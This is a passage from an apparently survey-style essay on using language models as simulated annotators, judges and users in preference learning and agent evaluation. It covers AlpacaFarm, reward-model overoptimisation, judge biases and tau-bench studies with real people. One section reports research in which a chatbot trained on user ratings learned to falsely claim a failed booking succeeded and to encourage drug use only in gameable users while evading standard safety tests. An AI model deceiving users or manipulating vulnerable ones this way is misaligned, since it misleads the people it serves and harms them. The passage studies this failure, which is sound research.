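Dubois and colleagues cared more about how the training methods ranked. They trained models on the simulated labels and had the simulated pool judge them, then trained models on the human labels and had people judge those. The table shows how often the judges preferred each model's reply to one from Davinci003. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

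| Training method | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) on a learned reward | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Write 1,024 replies, return the one with the highest learned reward | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Imitate the replies that win such a selection | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| 52,000 example answers, no comparisons | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Starting model (10,000 example answers) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
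| Imitate the preferred reply in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The two rankings differ only in the order of the starting model and the model with more examples. Their Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.94. Only six of the 720 possible orders would agree at least this well, so the overall agreement is unlikely to be luck, even though some neighbours in the table are practically tied. The paper's headline figure of 0.98 also includes finished models such as GPT-4 and the untrained LLaMA. Those models test only the judging, and some are very easy to rank.

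The sizes of the effects matched less consistently. Reinforcement learning improved on the starting model by 10.1 points in simulation and 10.8 with people. Imitating the preferred replies made no difference in simulation but lowered performance by 6.4 points with people.

Settings did not carry over from simulated to human labels either. The penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point during reinforcement learning worked best at 0.002 with simulated labels and at 0.02 with human ones. When people judged the model trained on the noisy simulated labels, its win rate was 43%, no better than the starting model's 44%. AlpacaFarm can help a developer choose a method, but the developer then has to tune it and retrain the model on human labels.

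### How a ranking survives wrong labels

Suppose a simulated judge contradicts people on 35% of comparisons, regardless of which method wrote the replies. If people prefer a method's reply with probability w, the judge's win rate for it is

0.65 × w + 0.35 × (1 − w) = 0.35 + 0.30 × w

A method that wins 60% of comparisons judged by people wins 53% with this language-model judge, and one that wins 50% still wins 50%. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to three, so the experimenter needs about 11 times as many comparisons to detect it.

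A judge can agree with people on at least 90% of comparisons and still rank two methods in the wrong order. Suppose it contradicts people on only 10% of comparisons, but always in favour of a method that writes long replies. If that method wins 45% of the time with people, it wins 55% with the judge and overtakes a rival whose true rate is 50%.

Dubois and colleagues found that simulated annotators favour text from the model they run on, and this bias probably affected the results in AlpacaFarm. Nine of its 13 simulated annotators ran on ChatGPT or GPT-4. The simulated pool preferred ChatGPT's replies to Davinci003's 61.4% of the time, compared with 52.9% for people, and GPT-4's replies to Davinci003's 79.0% of the time, compared with 69.8% for people. The best model trained by reinforcement learning scored slightly higher than ChatGPT when people judged the replies, but 14.6 points lower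 than ChatGPT in simulation.

The six methods in the table avoid most of this problem because they all started from LLaMA 7B. Models from different companies don't share a starting model, so the problem can affect comparisons between them more.

Simulated raters can match people even when both share a bias. Crowd workers picked the longer reply 62% of the time, and the simulated pool picked it 64% of the time. Training on the comparisons also made replies longer. The starting model's replies averaged 278 characters, and picking the best of 16 by learned reward raised the average to 570. Some of the improvement in both columns may therefore come from length, and the agreement between the columns can't show whether the longer replies were more useful.

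### Training too hard on a learned reward

A learned reward is an estimate, and its errors matter more the harder a model trains on it. If longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, the learned reward may favour length in general. The chat model then writes fuller answers at first, which people like. Later it starts padding them, and the learned reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. This later stage is called overoptimisation.

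With human labels, Dubois and colleagues saw win rates rise, peak and fall as they trained longer or selected from more replies. The simulated pool with its reversed labels reproduced this pattern, but a single GPT-4 prompt did not. With that prompt, win rates kept rising, and selecting from 1,024 replies looked much better than reinforcement learning, the opposite of the result with people. The prompt agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, so checking label agreement would not have revealed these differences.

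The difference lay in consistency. The researchers measured how often one annotation differed from the majority of three others from the same source:

| Source of labels | Share differing from the majority |
|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 10% |
| Pool of 13 | 26% |
| People | 35% |
| Pool of 13 with reversed labels | 43% |

Tests that removed one component at a time showed that the reversed labels mattered most. The decline still occurred when the single GPT-4 prompt replaced the pool, but removing the reversed labels from the pool eliminated it.

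However, the researchers tried reversing 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced overoptimisation. The simulator matches people on this point partly because of that choice. The experiment shows that random label errors can cause a decline like the one with human labels, but the human one could also have come from mistakes that many people share.

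### A reward model in the person's place

The year before, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had measured the decline precisely by replacing the person with a fixed neural network. This "gold" reward model had six billion parameters and was trained on human comparisons. It acted as a synthetic oracle for text by always labelling the higher-scoring reply in a pair as the preferred one. Gao and colleagues collected 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with three million to three billion parameters. They then optimised a chat model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

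They described the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chat model's replies have moved from those of the starting model. For picking the best of n replies, it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed two curves:

- Best of n: R = d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α sets how fast the score rises at first and β how strongly it then bends down. For best of n, the peak is at d = α/(2β). As an illustration with invented values, take α = 1 and β = 0.25:

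| Replies to choose from | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 replies would then be worse than choosing from ten. Gao and colleagues fixed the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, and it still held. Few results with simulated users have passed a test in which the prediction came before the data.

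Larger proxies led to less overoptimisation, and the constants changed smoothly with size, so the researchers could predict the peak score for a proxy of a given size. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A larger chat model gained less from the training but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence.

These measurements were possible because the gold model stayed fixed and could give every reply an exact score on the same scale, as often as the researchers wanted. At AlpacaFarm's rate of 30 cents each, 100,000 human comparisons would have cost $30,000, and the researchers would still have needed many votes per reply to estimate a score. The researchers also tried drawing the labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, but the results were noisier.

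The score fell even though these labels contained no random errors, so overoptimisation doesn't require noise. This seems to conflict with AlpacaFarm, where the consistent GPT-4 annotator produced no decline, but the two experiments differ in how capable the reward model was and how strongly they optimised against it. AlpacaFarm's reward model had seven billion parameters and its selection stopped at 1,024 replies, while many of the proxies were far too small to copy the gold model. The GPT-4 annotator might have produced a decline under stronger optimisation.

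Gao and colleagues also analysed a proxy equal to the true reward plus independent, well-behaved noise. Optimising such a proxy yields less true reward than it predicts, but never lowers the true reward. They attribute the decline in true reward that they observed mainly to replies unlike those the proxy was trained on, such as answers much longer than any in its training data.

The set-up's main omission is the difference between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot hand in the 2017 research on human preferences, which learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. The gold model's choices define what is good, so it can't be fooled in this sense. The gold and proxy models also had the same architecture and may have shared blind spots. If so, the gold model would be easier for the proxies to imitate than a person would be.

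*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The curve fitted well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data don't establish which formula is better. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments varied the number of comparisons but didn't find an explicit law for its effect, which a developer would need when deciding how many human labels to buy.

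### Showing that a failure is possible

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to study whether a chatbot trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could learn to manipulate those users.

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to behave safely. Another copy of the same model played most of the users, and GPT-4o-mini rated replies in one of the four settings. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, received their ratings and trained on them. For example, users tended to give the chatbot low ratings when it admitted that a ticket-booking tool had failed, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second language model to filter out harmful conversations, the chatbot instead learned to talk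 users out of booking.

Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot in a therapy-like setting where only 2% of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning that those users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The chatbot learned to encourage such behaviour in those users and behaved properly with the rest. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't change.

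Targeting works because the chatbot can tell users apart. If all users looked the same to it, a harmful reply would win approval from 2% of them and lose it from the rest, so training would discourage it. The simulated users' background descriptions hinted at who was gullible or dependent, but the result also held without explicit hints.

This result shows that the behaviour can happen, so the simulated users don't need to be typical. The researchers wrote the reward for harmful replies into the users, but not the targeting. The chatbot had safety training and might never have discovered behaviour so unlike its own, but it did. Similar behaviour appeared with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

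The experiment gives no rate for real people because the researchers chose the 2%. A rate would depend on how many real users reward harmful replies, how often they leave ratings, and how clearly their messages identify them. Repeating the training with a thousand seeds would not measure any of these. Williams and colleagues say their simulated feedback doesn't represent users in general, and argue only that it is plausible for some minorities of users. They didn't test real users because of the cost and the ethical problems, but they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions.

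### Newer models against human votes

The models in AlpacaFarm's pool are now several generations old. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested five newer ones on 4,000 comparisons of nine chat models from 2025. The comparisons came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between replies from two anonymous models. One of the hypotheses they registered in advance was that the judges would disagree with many single votes but rank the models much as people did.

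Agreement on single votes was low, as expected. Cohen's κ, which has the same scale as Fleiss' κ but compares only two raters, had a median of 0.22. This low value is partly an artefact, because the sample contained no human ties, while the judges declared ties in 12% to 22% of cases. Each of those ties counted as a disagreement. Each comparison also had only one human vote, and that person may have had unusual tastes.

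The rankings varied much more between judges than Han and Kim had expected:

| Judge | κ with single votes | Pairs of models ranked differently from people (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 |

As in AlpacaFarm, many of the first two judges' labels differed from the voters', but the rankings were nearly the same. A random ranking would get 18 pairs wrong on average, so GPT-6 Luna was only slightly better than chance, possibly because it ran with its reasoning turned off. The larger and more capable Claude models matched voters less well than the cheap Haiku did. They may have put more weight on correctness than casual voters do, but the study didn't test this.

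With Haiku or Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts were enough to recover the voters' preference on 22 of the 23 pairs of models where that preference was clear. With Opus, even 100 verdicts were not enough on eight of the 23. Opus did worse because its errors favoured one side. It scored models from Anthropic, its own developer, ten points higher than voters did, and models from Mistral and Alibaba 16 to 19 points lower. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, favoured Anthropic's models by 25 points, so self-preference isn't the only bias of this kind.

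*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described judges' biases towards the first reply, longer replies and their own replies. These biases persist. Arena, the organisation behind the website, reported in September 2026 that language-model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. A judge may sometimes be right to prefer its own answers, and *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing measures for confusing a model's bias with its ability to write good answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that length bias differs between model families, so corrections may not transfer between judges.

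Adding more judges has limited benefit. Han and Kim describe an analysis by Arena in which twelve models judged the same comparisons. Even when all twelve chose the same reply, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in chatbot replies, a majority vote of eight judges predicted human choices worse than one small model trained on human preferences.

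A researcher therefore has to check each judge on the task it will be used for. On the same 100 samples in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the majority of three experts 75.3% of the time and Claude-4-Sonnet 50.0%. Han and Kim recommend using a small set of human labels to find which judge suits the task. If the aim is to rank systems, the researcher should also check the judge's rankings. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) used AlpacaFarm's human labels to test judges on both single labels and system rankings, and the judges that did best on single labels were often not the best at ranking systems.

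These tests mostly compare judges on existing replies. They update AlpacaFarm's results on simulated judges, but not its finding that methods rank in the same order whether they are trained on simulated or human labels.

### Which people the judge resembles

How well a judge can do also depends on how much people agree. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), human annotators agreed strongly (κ = 0.80), and 27 of 54 language models reached their level. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people judging the quality of arguments agreed only 56% of the time, while a language model matched the majority 72% of the time. The first figure measures agreement between two individuals and the second measures agreement with a majority. If all the questions were equally divisive, 56% agreement between two people would mean that each sides with the majority about 67% of the time, which is the fairer figure to compare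 with the model's 72%.

When people agree even less, there may be no shared human ranking for a language model to match. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) compares ways of learning the preferences of people with different values. Two people who ranked the same four replies chose the same winner 33% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Language-model judges also disagreed with people and with one another about which method was best, although that test covered only 32 cases.

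Some of the disagreement follows social groups. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 language models with 971 people who had rated the politeness, intimacy or offensiveness of short texts. It compared the full distribution of ratings because averages can hide differences. For example, four men and four women gave a comment about abortion laws the same average offensiveness rating, but the men's ratings were all near the middle, while two women found it not offensive at all and one found it very offensive.

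When the models were given no description of a rater, their ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people. For models without instruction training (the stage that teaches a model to follow requests), matching Black raters as closely as they matched White raters would have required moving more than a third of the predicted ratings by one step on the five-point scale. The gap was about half as large for models with that training. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found a similar pattern in judgements of what is legally reasonable, where models responded more like older, White, male and more educated people.

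Occhipinti and colleagues gave models descriptions of the rater's gender, age, race and education. For instruction-trained models, the average effect was close to zero, but that average is misleading because the descriptions brought predictions closer to majority groups and moved them further from minority groups, most of all for offensiveness.

The ratings in this study are of posts and emails, not chatbot replies, but the same bias could change a ranking of training methods. Suppose one method trains a model to adapt its replies to each user, and another trains it to give everyone the reply that White, college-educated raters like best. A language-model judge whose ratings resemble those raters' would miss much of the first method's benefit to other people and rank that method too low.

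## Language models playing users: tests against real people

Besides judging replies as a rater does, a user also decides what to tell the system, when to object and when to stop. In many tests of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with software tools, a language model plays the customer and makes these decisions. Two studies from 2026 used real people instead, both on the same benchmark.

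### A customer with written instructions

Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced the benchmark, τ-bench, in 2024. It contains 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline. One language model plays the customer, following written instructions, and a second acts as the agent, which never sees those instructions. In one shop task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no clicky keyboard that is also full-size and backlit, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, look up the order, obey the shop's rules and make the changes in a database.

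At the end, a program checks whether the database matches the single correct outcome and whether the agent's messages include every fact the customer needed to know. The agent succeeds only if both checks pass.

The instructions are the ground truth, but a language model has to turn them into a conversation. The model determines the wording, how much the customer reveals at once and how the customer reacts when the agent gets something wrong, so two models given the same instructions can simulate customers who behave quite differently.

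### Changing only the user model

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks and changed only the model that played the customer.

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
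| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

The gap between the two Claude models is 8.9 points, with a standard error of √(3.3²/3 + 3.5²/3), or 2.8. With three runs each, the 95% interval is about 1 to 17 points. This is the largest gap among the six pairs, and it would not be statistically significant after correcting for all six comparisons. The user model probably matters, but three runs are too few to measure by how much. Seshadri and colleagues add that Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the tasks during training, and they can't separate the effect of that exposure from the effect of its greater ability.

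The range was much wider in *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), where an assistant watches a simulated user work and offers advice. With the same assistant and the same 90 cooking episodes, the share of tasks finished in time ran from 2.2% to 28.9%.

| Model playing the cook | Finished in time | Finished at all | Words spoken per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.2% | 27.8% | 424 |
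| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21.1% | 52.2% | 147 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.3% | 48.9% | 215 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.9% | 56.7% | 229 |

Most of that range comes from one small model, which Zheng and colleagues suspect could not follow the complicated instructions for playing a user. The other three differ by at most 7.8 points. If the runs are independent, the standard error of that difference is 6.4 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

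A weak user model distorts scores more here than in τ-bench's shop, where the agent does the work and the customer only talks. In the kitchen, the user does the cooking and can ruin a dish however good the advice is, so a low score alone doesn't show whether the assistant or the user failed.

The same problem affects training. Zheng and colleagues trained a small assistant with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the cook, and its success rate on 30 scenarios not used in training rose from 33.3% to 42.2%. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the cook, the trained assistant scored 67.8% and the untrained one 64.4%. That gain of 3.3 points has a standard error of about 6 points, so the experiment can't show whether the improvement carries over to another simulated user, let alone to a person.

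### The same tasks with people

To choose tasks for their human study, Seshadri and colleagues ran each shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They sorted the tasks into six levels by number of successful runs, from zero to five, and picked three from each level. They recruited nine groups of about 40 people each, except for one group of 22. Six groups were Americans of different ages and dialects, and the other three were young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria.

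Each participant played the customer in four of the 18 tasks, with GPT-4o still as the agent. Seshadri and colleagues removed names and personality cues from the instructions and asked participants to behave naturally but not to invent information. Like Christiano and colleagues' contractors, the participants pursued goals they had been given.

The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants. With the simulated customer it had succeeded 50.0% of the time on these tasks, a figure that follows from picking equal numbers at every level. A gap of 4.8 points looks small, but an average can conceal large errors in opposite directions. Seshadri and colleagues therefore calculated a calibration error:

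calibration error = w₁|h₁ − s₁| + w₂|h₂ − s₂| + … + w₆|h₆ − s₆|

Here h is the success rate with people at each level, s is the rate with the simulated customer, and w is the level's share of the human conversations. If the simulator's success rate were 10 points too high on half the tasks and 10 points too low on the rest, its average would be right but its calibration error would be 10 points.

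For the American participants, the error was 15.1 points. The gaps were largest on tasks where the agent never succeeded with the simulated customer but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and on tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer but 39.0% of the time with people. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks and overestimates them on moderately difficult ones.

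If every level has equal weight, their averages also imply that the gaps at the other four levels average roughly 9.7 points. Nearly all of these gaps must be overestimates for the overall human average to be as low as 45.2%. The simulator was therefore too optimistic at every level except the lowest.

### What five runs can measure

The measurement is also least reliable at the lowest level. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it fails five times in a row with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the simulated rate can easily be 0%. When people then succeed 20% of the time, the simulator appears to have underestimated the agent, even if it behaves exactly like a person.

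The size of this effect depends on how the true rates are spread. Suppose that every rate between 0% and 100% is equally common. Tasks with k successes in five runs then have an average true rate of (k + 1)/7:

| Successes in five runs | Simulated rate | Average true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% |
| 1 | 20% | 29% |
| 2 | 40% | 43% |
| 3 | 60% | 57% |
| 4 | 80% | 71% |
| 5 | 100% | 86% |

A perfect simulator would then have a calibration error of 8.6 points. With only three tasks per level, chance in the selection of tasks raises the expected error to about 11 points. The error of 15.1 is not far above that. The expected error would be smaller if the agent almost always or almost never succeeded on most tasks, and larger if intermediate success rates were more common.

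Chance may also explain another of the study's results. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to be less polite and reran the 18 tasks, 11 changed difficulty level, which they take as a sign that difficulty estimates are sensitive to the prompt. But if the tasks' true rates are evenly spread, repeating the five runs with the original prompt would also change the level of about 11 tasks.

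Sorting the tasks with one set of runs and measuring the simulated success rate with another would fix this problem. The second set would give the true rate for tasks that landed in the lowest level by bad luck, so the comparison with people would be fair.

### Whom the simulated customer resembles

Every group did the same tasks, so sorting errors can't explain the differences between groups. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White participants who mostly spoke Standard American English, and 39.4% with Black participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. After adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for the first group. The gap widened with age. Among people over 55, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from the group of 22.

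The calibration error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English, about what a perfect simulator would get in the example above, and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer relying on the simulated customer would have had a fairly accurate idea of how well the agent served the first group but overestimated how well it served the second by more than ten points.

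The agent took the right action with the wrong details more often for African American Vernacular English speakers than for the comparison group (39.0% of tasks against 25.2%), which might mean it misunderstood them. But the two groups differed in race as well as dialect, and participants reported their own dialect in a questionnaire, so the result doesn't show that dialect in the messages caused the failures. The differences between young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria were small and not statistically significant.

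Giving the simulated customer a nationality did not reliably reduce the calibration error. Seshadri and colleagues added a typical first name and a city to the prompt, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. The error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 for Kenyans and hardly changed for Nigerians. Each new prompt meant sorting the tasks again, so some of these changes are probably due to chance. Occhipinti and colleagues had similarly mixed results when they described raters to language models.

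### Whose mistake it was

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulated customer, and judged who was at fault in each. The agent alone was at fault in 24.5% of the human conversations and 48.9% of the simulated ones, and the customer alone in 62.2% and 40.0%, respectively. People misunderstood their instructions or followed only part of them, while the simulated customer followed its instructions more exactly. A developer who studied only simulated failures would fix the agent's errors but might never learn how the agent copes with a confused customer.

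Some of the human mistakes may come from the role-play. Someone who is paid to exchange an imaginary keyboard can forget that it has to be backlit. A person who wants a backlit keyboard is less likely to forget, and changing their mind isn't a mistake. The success rate of 45.2% may therefore underestimate the rate for real customers, and part of the gap between people and the simulator may disappear when people act on their own preferences.

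### An index of likeness

In a second, larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States for all 165 shop and airline tasks. Three separate groups each covered every task once, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers and scored each model on a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100.

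The index is the average of six scores. Four of them describe conversation: style, how the customer gives information, how the customer asks for and expresses clarity, and how the customer reacts to errors. Each of these four combines several simple counts, such as the share of messages that contain a polite word. For a count with value M for the model and H for people, the score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

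GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 100 × (2 × 15.3) / (49.0 + 15.3), or 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7. The fifth score is 100 minus the calibration error in points. The sixth measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

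| Score | People compared with other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 26.4 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 50.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 48.9 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 72.7 |
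| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models. People score 92.7 rather than 100 because groups of people also differ from one another, and this human baseline makes the index easier to interpret than a raw percentage. Newer and more capable models did not reliably score higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, well below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7.

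The index is a poor guide to whether a simulator will measure an agent's success correctly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's calibration error was 8.1 points, the same as the error between two groups of people, but its index was only 60.3. GPT-5.1 had a much higher index and about twice the calibration error. More than 40% of the gap between DeepSeek and people comes from style, which includes how often the customer uses dashes. Dashes are a good way to recognise a language model, but they are unlikely to affect whether an agent books the right flight. Zhou and colleagues call the index a summary and recommend reporting its parts separately.

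The counts also describe whole populations, so a simulator in which every customer is polite in 15% of messages would match a population in which 15% of customers are always polite and the rest never are. An agent that handles only polite people well would perform very differently with the two groups.

### "Easy mode" and the hardest tasks

Zhou and colleagues argue that simulated customers put agents in an "easy mode". The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. It did worse with four models trained to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people, which the researchers attribute to those models' trouble following complex instructions.

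A simulated customer can make the agent's work easier, as happened in one product return. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human customer typed only those, then gave a user name when the agent couldn't find the account. GPT-4o, playing the customer, answered in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, compared with eight for the person. People also objected more sharply when the agent was wrong, while simulated customers tended to suggest another approach politely.

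This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't isolate it, because the simulators differed from people in many ways at once. The researchers tried to correct the behaviour on 50 tasks by telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. It became less polite and revealed less at the start, as intended. But it expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, compared with 6% for people, and its calibration error rose from 18 points to 29.

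In both studies, the agent did better on average with simulated customers than with people. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulation makes agents look worse on the hardest tasks, which appears to conflict with the other study, but this seems to have happened at only one of the six difficulty levels. The simulated success rate at that level was zero, so any success with people would make it an underestimate.

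Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by sorting tasks according to the agent's average success over all 31 simulators. That average is much steadier than one from five runs and doesn't depend on the simulator they were scoring. With this method GPT-4o had a calibration error of 9.6 points, slightly more than the 8.1 between groups of people. The agent, tasks and participants also differed, so the sorting may not account for the whole drop from 15.1.

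Zhou and colleagues' human results may also be somewhat too favourable. They used GPT-5 to check whether each participant had played the role well and answered the survey thoughtfully, and kept only the conversations that passed. One of the researchers checked a sample of 51 by hand and judged 40 of them good, but GPT-5 rejected six of those 40. If it tended to reject curt or muddled customers, the remaining people would resemble simulated customers more than the full group did.

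### Ratings from simulated customers

After each conversation, people and language models filled in the same survey about the agent. Zhou and colleagues looked closely at GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was about average. It rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-option scale, and scored 0.83 points higher on a five-point question about using the agent again. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had succeeded.

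If simulated customers inflated every agent's rating by the same amount, comparisons between agents would not change. But a simulated customer may rate nearly every agent highly, which leaves little difference to measure. Zhou and colleagues could not test whether simulated customers and real people rank agents the same way, because their human study included only one agent.

People's ratings also disagreed with τ-bench's own grading. Of the conversations the program marked as failures, the human customers considered 70.6% successful. Of those it marked as successes, they considered 33% failed or only partly successful. Some of the benchmark's tasks have known faults, and its strict database comparison can reject a reasonable solution. But customers can't see the database, so an agent can satisfy them by wrongly claiming success, as Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot learned to do.

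### Preferences written in a profile

Each simulated customer in τ-bench has one errand. To simulate someone with lasting preferences, designers give the language model playing the user a written profile. Zheng and colleagues' simulated cooks, for example, differ in skill, trust in AI, speed and tolerance of interruptions. The assistant learns about speed and tolerance of interruptions from the preferences the user states, but has to infer skill and trust from what the user does.

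They compared these simulated cooks with 45 people who used the same simulated kitchen. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.98 for how requests for guidance varied with the user's tolerance of interruptions, and 0.88 for how disagreement varied with trust. It was only 0.05 for how often users spoke, because the simulated cooks talked far more. An assistant that waits for people to mention what they want would get much less help from real cooks than from the simulated ones.

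A profile can also come from a real person's conversation. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used 351 sessions in which people worked with an agent on projects such as web apps, games and designs. From each session, a program extracted the person's goal, requirements, preferences, manner and reasons for stopping. A simulated user with this profile then repeated the project with a different agent. The new agent produces different work, so the person's original answers no longer fit, and the simulated user has to apply the person's standards to work the person never saw.

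This is closer to preference learning than τ-bench is, because the feedback itself is the result. For each agent, the researchers counted reactions and calculated

satisfaction = (acceptances + stops − corrections − rejections) / all reactions

A session with three acceptances, two corrections and one stop scores (3 + 1 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. The researchers ranked nine agents this way and compared the order with one based on about 1,000 other real sessions per agent. The best of six simulators put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as real users did. The simulator that most resembled people across the population matched real users on 26 pairs. The difference of four pairs is too small to show that either simulator ranks agents better, but it gives no evidence that the more lifelike one does.

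The score counts every user who stops as satisfied, but people also stop when they give up. A simulated user that gives up too easily would therefore make bad agents look good.

Individual conversations show why simulated users judge some pairs wrongly. In one project, the user wanted a name, description, logo and banner for a video channel. One agent delivered the logo and banner as image files, while another delivered only text prompts for generating them elsewhere. The same simulated user told both agents that the result was perfect. In another project, the profile required an image in 8K resolution, but the simulated user dropped that requirement and approved an image a quarter as wide.

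### Checking the checks

To find out whether existing tests would detect such failures, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten faults in their own simulator. For example, they told it to favour one agent, approve broken work, drop requirements or change its goal. Three earlier sets of tests detected six, five and six of the ten faults. None detected the favouritism, which would most directly harm a comparison of agents. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but they had designed both the faults and the tests.

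Detecting a fault across hundreds of conversations is also much easier than identifying individual faulty conversations. A filter based on the researchers' best score for single conversations would keep only 10% of the sound conversations if it were set to let through 5% of the faulty ones.

One planted fault, which forced the simulator to stop early, made it look more human. The normal version talked for longer than real users, so stopping early brought its average length closer to theirs, and some similarity scores improved. The averages couldn't show that the simulated users were stopping before they had inspected the work.

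Another fault was in the profiles. If a person was annoyed because the original agent kept failing, the program may record annoyance as part of that person's character. The simulated user then stays critical of a new agent that does everything right. This problem is hard to avoid because a record of someone's reactions always reflects what they were reacting to. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues cite *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) on it.

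Corrections raise a similar difficulty, because a person who tells an agent to shorten a paragraph might want short paragraphs everywhere or only in that document. *TellOnce* (2026) checked simulated corrections at 790 points from five researchers, and recovered the underlying preference in 66.8% of real corrections. Because the 790 points come from only five people, they are better evidence about those five than about anyone else, and researchers may explain their corrections more clearly than most users do.

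### Preferences that people have not formed yet

A designer can forbid the simulated user to add anything to its profile. This prevents the language model from inventing a taste halfway through a conversation, and it lets the experimenter check what the learner inferred against a fixed list. Seshadri and colleagues gave their human participants much the same rule. However, when the agent asks about something outside the profile, the simulated user can only say it is unsure, whereas a person at home would often think about the question and come up with an answer.

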